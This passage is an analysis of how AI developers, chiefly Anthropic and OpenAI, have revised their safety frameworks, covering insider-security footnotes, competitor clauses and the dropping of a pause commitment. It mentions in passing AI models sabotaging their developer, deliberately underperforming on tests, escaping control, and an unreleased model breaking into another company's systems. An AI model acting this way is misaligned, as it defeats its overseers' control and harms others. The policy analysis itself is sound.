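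In a LessWrong discussion titled *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commenter went further and called the new policy "almost maximally flexible", saying it had no predefined evaluations, safeguards or responses to results. The commenter was wrong about the responses. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If it then could not put the required safeguards or an equivalent in place, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Seven months later, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, so it released the model under ASL-3.

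Like SaferAI's later scores, these scores rate only the document, so Anthropic could have spent the year learning about tests while loosening everything else and still have seen a fall of 0.3 points.

### Version 2.1 and the promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would not have a dangerous model without knowing what the next sign of danger would look like. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, appeared the day Claude Opus 4 was released and argued that the company may have abandoned this promise.

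A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied in an update that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, and that the current policy did not specify them.

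Both were partly right. In version 2.0 Anthropic had promised to add the ASL-4 thresholds, and in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, it added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split the threshold for automated research in two. But Anthropic still had not defined the ASL-4 safeguards, and it wrote in the changelog that it would not maintain its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It replaced that commitment with a promise to reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The policy's web page mentioned the new promise but not the commitment it replaced.

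Anthropic said the old promise added needless complexity because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a lesson of sorts, since the company had found while rewriting its policy that the levels didn't fit, but the lesson concerns how to organise the document. Anthropic could have dropped the numbered levels and still published, before releasing Claude Opus 4, the tests that would show the next danger approaching. It did test the model against the higher thresholds and concluded that ASL-4 was unnecessary, but outsiders lost the chance to see the tests before the results.

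### The insider footnote of May 2025

Lovely's report did not address the change Anthropic had made eight days earlier. In version 2.2, the company revised a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model's weights. The main text of the ASL-3 security standard lists employees among the threats it covers, but the footnote limits that coverage.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
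|---|---|---|
| Covered | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk", from people without access to systems that process model weights |
| Not covered | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All state-compromised insiders, and "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends only on access. Thieves with a login to a system that processes model weights count as sophisticated and those without one count as basic, whatever their skill. Anthropic called this "a minor revision" on its website. Whether it was minor depends on how many employees can get such access and which systems count, neither of which Anthropic published. If most technical staff qualify, the new footnote excludes most of the people best placed to steal a model.

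In October 2024, Anthropic had planned controls for these same people. It intended to remove lasting, highly privileged access to the weights and grant temporary access only with a justification and another employee's approval. Anthropic did not abandon these plans, and in *Activating ASL3 protections* it reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, so that a thief copying such large files would be easier to catch. Both measures can stop an insider, but with version 2.2 Anthropic gave up the commitment that its controls would be good enough against insiders with access.

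Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reprints the company's full explanation from the changelog of version 2.2. For weapons, the company argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to make this possible, and that the few employees capable of theft add little to the risk. For the lower of the two research thresholds, it argued that the danger comes from AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal them.

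This explanation is better than simply appealing to flexibility, but it fails the test of stated reasons. Anthropic republished the old footnote unchanged in version 2.1 on 31 March, and cited nothing it had observed between then and 14 May. The argument about jailbreaks would have been just as strong in October 2024.

This reasoning also has gaps. An employee who steals a model can sell it or post it online, giving many people an unguarded copy. Criminal groups, which ASL-3 security still has to stop, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so weak protection against insiders can weaken protection against these groups too. And if the danger at the lower research threshold doesn't depend on theft, it is unclear why Anthropic still required ASL-3 security there.

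### Why the timing proves little by itself

The approaching launch probably had something to do with the change, which came eight days before it. If a developer launched four major models a year and revised its policy on random days, only about 9% of its revisions would fall within the eight days before a launch.

But an honest revision would also tend to come before a launch. While a threshold is far away, nobody needs to know exactly what a phrase like "most insider risk" means. As a model gets close, the security team has to turn the phrase into actual controls. Suppose the team finds that 300 employees can request access to the weights, and that the old wording might require a colleague to inspect every command they run. The company has now learned both that its rule was vague and that following it would slow research. Because it learned both at the same time, the date of the revision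 can't show which one led the company to revise the rule.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company prepared ASL-3 protections after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected that models in the near future might. Those months of preparation would have taught Anthropic a lot about what its standard demanded, which supports interpreting the change as institutional learning. They also make the late change harder to excuse, because Anthropic could have included an early lesson in version 2.1, six weeks before, or described what it found if the lesson came in the last few weeks.

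Like a weakened requirement, a revision shortly before a launch is likely under both readings, so its timing alone should barely change anyone's mind.

### Whether the old rule would have stopped the launch

Timing becomes much stronger evidence if the company was about to break the old rule and the new wording made the same conduct compliant. To check this, an observer would need to compare what Anthropic's controls could do on 13 May with what the old footnote required.

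If the controls already dealt with most insider risk, the launch didn't depend on the revision. Otherwise, the old policy would have required Anthropic to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, or else delete the weights. Anthropic would also have had to pause training on models of similar or greater ability. These requirements would have given it a strong reason to change the footnote.

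The duty may also have begun before the launch. Under both versions, ASL-3 security covered storing a model as well as releasing it, and applied once Anthropic could no longer show that the model was safely below the threshold. The company has not said when it reached that point with Claude Opus 4. If it was before 14 May, the old footnote applied for at least a few days, during which Anthropic needed either adequate controls or interim measures.

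The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic's controls met the old standard. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats". A company that fell short of the old standard could have written this, but so could one that met it and was working towards the next, since even the old footnote excluded the most sophisticated insiders. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked.

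The old rule was also vague because nobody had defined "most insider risk", so even a full audit might not have shown a clear breach. Anthropic could therefore probably have left the footnote alone and claimed to comply. Its decision to change the text is some evidence against decoupling, though quite compatible with loosening.

A dated audit would be the most useful evidence. If independent security testers had reported in early May that the controls met the old standard, the suspicion would largely disappear. If they had reported that the controls met only the standard Anthropic was about to adopt, it would be much more likely that the rewrite loosened a commitment, though the company might still have had a sound argument that the old standard was excessive.

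### Giving notice of a change

A notice period would deal with the problem in advance. When Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back, Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy at any time and pointed to its defined process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process does not specify how long the company must wait before a change takes effect.

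In version 2.2 Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, without setting a minimum period. In version 3.0 it promised to publish them "prior to or on" the effective date, so a new rule can now apply on the day outsiders first see it. If Anthropic had needed to give thirty days' notice in May 2025, the narrower footnote would have taken effect on 13 June. The company would have had to launch Claude Opus 4 under the old standard, wait three weeks, or openly declare an exception, and outsiders would have learned more from any of these than they did from the revision.

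The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by an Anthropic employee, notes that the company has always been able to revise its policy. A notice period would preserve that ability but make it less useful for rescuing a particular launch. Kydland and Prescott suggested two years for government rules, but that would be far too long here, since Anthropic's policy was just twenty months old in May 2025. A few weeks or months would be more realistic. Stricter rules could take effect immediately, since there is no reason to delay them.

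A company could get around this by announcing looser commitments early, since it knows its launch schedule. Anthropic, for example, expected months in advance that it would need ASL-3. But an early announcement would give security researchers and the company's own staff time to object before a finished model was waiting for release. A stricter version would keep the old text in force for any model already being tested, so the company could not change a standard after seeing which model would fail it.

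## Clauses that let a developer relax when rivals do: OpenAI's 2025 rewrite and others

A notice period would catch a developer that rewrites a rule just before a launch, but not one whose rules already allow it to relax its safeguards. Several frameworks have a competitor clause, which lets the developer lower its safeguards in response to its rivals' actions. OpenAI published the most detailed one on 15 April 2025, in a rewrite that also changed which risks it tracks and how it tests for them.

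### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) scored each model in four risk areas, from Low to Critical, and allowed release only if the score with safeguards in place was Medium or lower. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), changed the areas, the scale and the condition for release.

| Subject | Version 1 (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
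|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk of Medium or lower once safeguards are in place | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
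| Evidence that safeguards work | The capability tests, repeated with the safeguards on | A Safeguards Report |
| Fine-tuning in tests | Versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights |
| Rivals | No provision | Competitor clause |

OpenAI also created "research categories" for abilities that it considers potentially dangerous but not ready for thresholds. The five categories are working alone for long periods, self-replication, deliberately underperforming on tests, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to study these and develop tests, but none has a threshold that can block a release by itself. Two of them used to be part of the model autonomy category, which did have thresholds. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to this list because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

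OpenAI gives four reasons for the rewrite: its models would soon be capable enough to need real safeguards, it was releasing them more often, more companies were building frontier models, and the field had gained experience. The changelog presents the updates as reflecting what the company had learned, but only two of its twelve items identify something in version 1 that had failed or gone unused.

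One is the old way of checking safeguards, which OpenAI now calls "flawed". It doesn't explain the flaw, but a model trained to refuse questions about viruses will do badly on a virology test and may still answer them for anyone who finds a jailbreak. Repeating the test therefore measured the model's tendency to refuse more than its safety. This is a real lesson, and the new method follows from it. In a Safeguards Report, staff list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, give evidence of how well these work, and estimate the remaining risk. Against malicious users, for example, they might argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trusted people have access.

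OpenAI also commits to choosing a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't include any pass marks. AI Lab Watch welcomed the new attention to models that act against the company during internal use, which version 1 had covered in a single sentence, but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. OpenAI describes its examples as illustrations because the right safeguards depend on the launch. That explains why there is no fixed list, but OpenAI could still state how sure it has to be that its safeguards work.

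Outsiders may also see less of these reports than they expect. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI planned to publish them with each new model, but in the framework OpenAI promises only "information about safeguards", which it may redact or summarise.

Second, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work. A Medium score didn't stop a release, but a move from Low to Medium gave outsiders early warning that a model was approaching the level at which the rule would apply. OpenAI still publishes test results, so a patient reader can follow the trend, but the company no longer rates a model until it reaches High.

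### Why persuasion left the framework

Persuasion was the only area OpenAI removed altogether. Axios, in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), pointed out that the company's recent models had already reached Medium in persuasion. The next level, High, would have triggered the old release condition, though no published result had put a model at that level.

OpenAI's stated reason is that persuasion doesn't meet its new criteria for tracked risks. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with the tools available before frontier AI, and either immediate or irremediable. A harm counts as "severe" if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI argues that many of the dangers of AI persuasion need a society-wide response, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content.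 It says it will itself restrict political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted this argument for Medium risks but not for higher ones. Version 1 defined High persuasion as roughly the skill of someone who can change a country's course, and Critical as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He argued that society could not cope with the Critical level, and that a developer has to track such a risk long before it becomes a problem.

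OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails. It could argue that the danger is not yet plausible or measurable because nobody has shown a model coming near that level, but it had just created the research categories for dangers that nobody can measure well, and persuasion would have fitted there. The criteria aren't evidence of learning either, because OpenAI introduced them in the same document that excluded persuasion. It credits them partly to Meta's framework and cites no finding about persuasion.

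OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators. The framework includes harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories, as the European Union's code of practice requires. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no capability levels for it, and maintains that monitoring after release may work better than testing before. OpenAI has therefore kept its 2025 argument even where a regulator expects it to address the subject. This is some evidence that the company believes the argument, though it also benefits by avoiding a test that could delay a launch.

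### Fine-tuned models

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to a change that the company had left out of its changelog. Under version 1, OpenAI promised to test models it had fine-tuned (trained further) for particular kinds of misuse. A model with extra training in virology, for example, may show abilities that the ordinary version doesn't. Version 2 mentions such fine-tuning only for models whose weights OpenAI will release, and OpenAI keeps the weights of most of its models private. The closest changelog entry lists "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities.

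Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, and he thought it better for a company to remove a promise than to keep it and ignore it. But he wanted OpenAI to say openly that it had backed away. Mowshowitz also warned that the changelog was incomplete. Zhu later counted the material changes and found that OpenAI had fully announced fewer than half of them, which supports both critics.

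The change itself is defensible. Most customers can't retrain the model, and OpenAI treats a decision to let them do so as a reason to reassess the model. Its testers also use a version that almost never refuses, so the results don't depend on the model's willingness to help. However, anyone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model. OpenAI requires its stronger security controls only for models that reach High. If its tests leave out fine-tuning, they may underestimate what a thief could do with a model, and OpenAI may protect that model less well as a result.

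A footnote covers a different case, in which OpenAI itself fine-tunes or compresses a model it has already judged to be below High. The new model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe the model's abilities have grown significantly. This avoids repeating tests on near-identical models, but a series of updates, each too small to count, could produce a model that differs a good deal from the one OpenAI tested.

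The Decoder also noted that the rewrite followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Version 2 relies more on automated tests, which OpenAI says it needs to keep pace with frequent releases, and reserves slower expert studies for cases that need them. This is a sensible way to test many models quickly, but OpenAI chose how often to release them, so the need to keep up isn't evidence that the quicker tests are good enough.

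### The conditions in OpenAI's clause

The competitor clause applies when another company develops or releases a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only release, so the clause is broader than the announcement suggests. Outsiders can test a released model, but they know very little about one that a rival keeps in-house.

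OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It could buy access to the rival's model, test it for dangerous abilities and try to jailbreak it. Safeguards that customers don't see, such as account monitoring and weight security, would be much harder to assess. OpenAI doesn't commit to having anyone outside the company check its conclusion. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision, and the board may reverse it.

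If the rival's conduct qualifies, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires, but only in the same area of risk, so a rival's poorly safeguarded biology model would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".

This condition rests on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If a rival has released a model that will help anyone plan a cyberattack, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. OpenAI's filters then prevent fewer attacks but still hinder legitimate security researchers. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a second unguarded model still gives criminals different strengths to draw on and another chance to avoid detection.

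The marginal risk argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose each of two models has an independent 1% chance per year of escaping its operator's control and causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk from both is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as the first. OpenAI's clause covers safeguards against both kinds of danger and doesn't distinguish between them.

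OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, but the clause sets no deadline, so the acknowledgement could come on the day of a launch. OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are. If the rival later improves its safeguards, OpenAI has to improve its own enough to keep them more protective, though the clause doesn't require it to return to its original level.

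### How two careful firms could climb together

An invented example shows why the last condition matters most. Two firms each begin with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of contributing to a catastrophe. Each has a rule that lets it accept up to 10% more risk than the other. The first firm relaxes its safeguards until its risk is 1.1 in 1,000. The second may now go 10% above that, to 1.21. The first responds by moving to 1.33, and so on. After n steps, the risk of the firm that moved last is

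1.1ⁿ × the starting risk.

After ten steps this comes to 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the starting level. Neither firm has broken its rule at any point, and each could truthfully say it had stayed within 10% of its rival.

Requiring that each relaxation not "meaningfully" raise overall risk may fail to prevent this, because a firm could judge every 10% step too small to be meaningful. Requiring a firm that relaxes to stay more protective than its rival does prevent it. If the two firms are equally protective, neither can relax, since it would then be less protective than the other. If one is riskier, the other can relax but must remain less risky than its rival, so the higher of the two risks never rises.

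The condition is weak because it compares the developer with a rival and lets the developer choose the worst one. If a third firm without any framework runs a risk of 5 in 1,000, the other two could relax almost to that level, and only the condition about overall risk would limit them.

Firms also tend to overestimate each other's risk, because much of a rival's protection is secret. Suppose each firm overestimates the other's risk by 10% and then settles just below its estimate, at 1.09 times the rival's true risk. Each believes it is the more protective, yet after ten such steps the risk has grown to about 2.4 times its original level. OpenAI's requirements to confirm the facts rigorously and to share evidence are meant to prevent such errors, but they can do so only if the rival or an independent tester supplies reliable information.

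### How other developers word the exception

Anthropic had a clause of this kind from the start. Version 1.0 of its policy allowed substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. Ordinary commercial competition would not have met this condition.

In version 2.0, Anthropic widened the clause so that an ordinary rival could trigger it. The company could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation, but it did not promise to stay safer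 than the rival.

In an appendix on competitors in Version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delaying development if it leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant, and otherwise to at least matching its rivals' safety efforts. Rivals' conduct, previously grounds for an exception, now helps determine what the policy requires of the company.

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind dropped its condition about other developers' protocols, but it could still consider what other available models can do when judging whether a model's risk is acceptable. Rivals' conduct became one factor in an overall judgement, with no separate trigger and no duty to announce when it affected the result.

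Meta built the comparison with rivals into the threshold in its 2025 framework, which reserved the strictest response, stopping development, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and whose risk Meta could not reduce. Read literally, this threshold no longer covers a model once a rival's model enables the same scenario, so the requirement to stop would lapse without Meta relaxing any safeguard. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons avoids this problem by comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that a rival's later release can't change.

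| Wording | What lets the developer relax | Limit relative to the rival | Could two firms climb together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | An extreme emergency | None | Hardly, since competition alone is not an emergency |
| Anthropic 2.0 | A rival at a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None | Yes |
| Anthropic 3.0 | Rivals keep pace and do less about safety | At least match their efforts | No, but it could sink to their level |
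| OpenAI 2, competitor clause | A rival at High or Critical without comparable safeguards | More protective than the rival | No, if it judges the rival correctly |
| OpenAI 2, baseline risk | Any assessment of a High or Critical model | None | Yes |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Any assessment of acceptable risk | None | Yes |
| Meta 2025 | A rival's model already enables the scenario | None | Yes |

OpenAI also has a second, less conspicuous provision. When its internal advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning rivals' models and the public evidence of how well protected they are. None of the conditions in the competitor clause apply to this factor. The group could conclude that moderate safeguards are enough because dangerous models are already on the market, and OpenAI would not have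 to announce an adjustment because formally it would not have made one. The conditions in the competitor clause therefore constrain OpenAI less than they seem to.

### Permission given in advance

A developer that relaxes its safeguards under a published condition is still following its own rules, which anyone could have read beforehand. Such a clause may also be more honest than an absolute promise. If a company would in practice relax its safeguards after a rival released a model without them, readers are better off knowing. The clause might even discourage recklessness, since a rival gains less from skipping safeguards when others are free to respond.

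These points defend a company that uses a clause it already has better than one that adds a clause to an existing promise, as OpenAI did in 2025. The changelog says that OpenAI would "clarify" its focus on marginal risk, but version 1 contained no such exception. OpenAI's reason was the growing number of companies building frontier models. That reason was stronger by 2025, especially after Chinese developers released strong models that anyone could download. But the possibility of a careless rival was already clear in 2023, when Anthropic published its emergency clause three months before OpenAI's first version. By the test applied to Anthropic's rewrites, OpenAI had a reason it could have given at the outset, and perhaps some new evidence about how much it mattered.

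Critics also doubted that the conditions would hold under pressure. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Goldman and Kahn that the race to the bottom was speeding up. OpenAI uses the same phrase in the clause, saying it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid such a race. The disagreement is over whether a company can judge its competitors fairly when a finding against them would free it to launch. Aircraft makers can't skip their own tests by certifying that a competitor's plane is unsafe. If a government testing institute had to confirm that a rival's model was dangerous and poorly protected, that would answer most of this objection, and an honest developer would lose very little.

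Even so, OpenAI's clause has more of the features one would expect from a good-faith developer than the others do. It requires evidence about the rival, a public statement and a limit that rises with the rival. Anthropic's version 2.0 required the public statement but no limit, and Google DeepMind's provision requires neither.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

The April 2025 text, version 2, still seems to be in force. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it assessed Astra, its first Critical model, under that version. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November the company published *Managing frontier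 AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release, but it does not appear to have issued version 3 of the framework by early December.

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked its competitor clause either. It could have tried to when it released Astra, but in *Path to Astra* it relied on its own safeguards. For instance, it reported that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also did not cite rivals' actions as a justification in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release. No other developer seems to have announced that it was lowering a safeguard under such a clause, although when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026, it relied on the related argument that one company's pause achieves little if others carry on.

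OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes a different way of dealing with rivals, in which AI companies act together on the pace of development and governments help monitor and coordinate them. Under such an agreement, a firm that could verify its rivals' restraint would have less reason to relax its own commitments.

OpenAI has not used the clause, which is slight evidence against the suspicion that it wrote the clause as an escape route for its next launch. The evidence would be stronger without the provision on baseline risk. OpenAI's advisory group was supposed to consider rivals' models when it assessed Astra's safeguards, and the company has not said how much weight the group gave them.

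## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic apparently never used its competitor clause, which was an exception to its pause commitment. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3.0 of its policy and withdrew the commitment itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had argued for it inside the company since February 2025, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Few revisions come with so much public explanation, so this one is an unusually good case for checking whether a developer that drops its central promise has learned something.

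### What Anthropic removed and kept

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing safeguards | No training or deployment until the risk is acceptable | No general duty to pause; a duty to delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Help for beginners with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
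| Help for stronger groups with such weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, never fully defined | Safeguards like ASL-3 on more uses; tougher security becomes an industry recommendation |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's work | ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case" that Anthropic has dealt with the risks | Threshold removed |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | Security against state-backed theft, as staff generally understood it | Goals in a public Roadmap; tougher safeguards become an industry recommendation |
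| Sabotage by AI systems | Part of the affirmative case | Separate threshold; Anthropic describes the risk in regular reports |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Same category as chemical and biological weapons | Dropped without explanation |

As GovAI pointed out, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It kept its commitments for current models and dropped stricter ones for future models. One would expect the opposite from a company that merely found a promise burdensome. But the stricter commitments could soon have applied, since Anthropic's leaders, according to Karnofsky, saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years.

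The rewrite also changed the default. Version 2.2 started from strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if rivals lacked similar ones. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic strengthens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what rivals are doing, which it concedes will often be the case. The duty to pause would still have applied then under version 2.2, but version 3.0 allows the company to continue.

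### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and outside review

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a promise of more disclosure. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks. For each danger, the company must explain how a model could cause harm, what its tests found, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It must also discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations, whether it meets the matching standards, and why the benefits justify the risk. If it bases its case on marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

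Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and the public version has been cut so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers then get a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, or close relatives or partners there. Karnofsky thinks review should ideally become compulsory earlier, and attributes the late trigger partly to lack of time. He also says reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might be major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company.

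Anthropic started such reviews before it had to. METR (2026) examined the first report's section on automated research and published its review in May. It then published an updated version covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic wants the goals to be ambitious but achievable, says they are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. Karnofsky compares setting achievable goals to running a 5K, which he finishes faster when he aims for a personal record than for a world record. He admits that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report or set demanding goals, and hopes that outsiders will compare companies and put pressure on the worst. GovAI welcomed both documents but noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

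### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's announcement and Karnofsky's post make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Thresholds have proved ambiguous. A company can rarely show that a model has crossed one, so crossing it will not persuade governments or rivals to act.
2. Governments have not required the strong safeguards that Anthropic hoped they would.
3. One company may be unable to build the safeguards for more dangerous models in time, so keeping the promise could mean pausing for years.
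4. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones will take the lead, which could make the world more dangerous.
5. A company that has to pause when it declares a threshold met has a strong reason not to declare it.

Anthropic concludes that it should promise only what it can do alone and recommend the rest to the whole industry. As with the earlier rewrites, a reason is evidence of learning if it is based on something the company observed after writing the old rule.

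**Ambiguous thresholds.** This reason passes the test best. In its 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky helped develop, METR assumed that a company might one day be able to tell governments that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to convince others. More than nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk from its models was high.

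The evidence on automated research was even more limited. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

But the old policy already dealt with ambiguity by putting the burden of proof on Anthropic. That worked in May 2025 because the safeguards were manageable. Pausing for several years in every doubtful case would be far harder to sustain. So the ambiguity is a good reason to redesign the trigger, but it doesn't show that a dangerous model should no longer lead to a pause.

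Anthropic probably saved itself little work at the time by removing the lower research threshold, the one about entry-level researchers, although the timing looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold, and two weeks later it removed the threshold. Under the old rule, crossing it would have required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that report covered much of the same material.

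Karnofsky points out that companies first adopted these policies when the prospects for regulation were near their peak. Prominent scientists had just warned of catastrophe, Britain was about to host a summit on AI safety, and the US president was about to sign an executive order. Someone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected much stricter laws by 2026, so the lack of them was new information. But the possibility was obvious from the start, since METR's proposal discussed what to do if other companies rushed ahead and advocacy failed. Karnofsky also says that his pessimism about regulation was not recent and did not prompt the revision. And governments did do part of what Anthropic had hoped for, by requiring developers to publish frameworks.

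In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic recalls recognising in 2023 that it would probably find some later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards. Karnofsky also doubted at the time that a company could protect its model weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He assumed that companies would object to unachievable goals, or that someone would eventually "figure something out".

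Anthropic's main evidence for turning its security standard into an industry recommendation doesn't quite fit the change. It cites a RAND report that ranks security from level 1 to level 5 and describes level 5 as "currently not possible", but the standard is roughly level 4. Karnofsky argues that resisting state-backed attackers within two years would require a pause or something close to it, and he may well be right, but neither he nor Anthropic published an estimate of how long reaching level 4 would take.

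An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats the remark. Anthropic could have made this argument in 2023, and METR's proposal did warn that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones sped up. The argument also still rests on a forecast, because Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that no company had yet paused while others pressed on, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for.

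Anthropic calls the race a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all the companies held back but none wants to do so alone. Karnofsky doesn't see it as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity even if an agreement were available. If he is right, recommending safeguards to the industry will achieve little until a law requires them. GovAI accepts Anthropic's description but reached a similar practical conclusion, and criticised the company for lobbying less than it should have, given its own argument.

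Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities and that its safeguards were on track. He disliked working under that pressure, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. His account is valuable because insiders seldom admit such things and because it draws on experience of applying the rule. Still, people could have predicted the problem in 2023, because the rule let the company judge whether its models had crossed a threshold when declaring that they had would set its work back by years.

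Anthropic dealt with the pressure by removing its commitment to pause if it found that a model had crossed the threshold. It could instead have kept the commitment and let an outside body decide when a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky doesn't discuss this alternative, which would have been hard to set up for the reasons he gives about finding reviewers.

Karnofsky predicted that Anthropic would be more willing to declare thresholds met once it had removed its pause commitment. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the automated research threshold met on the basis of its expected progress. That fits the prediction, but AI had also become much better at research by then, which may also explain the declaration.

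### How firm the promise had been

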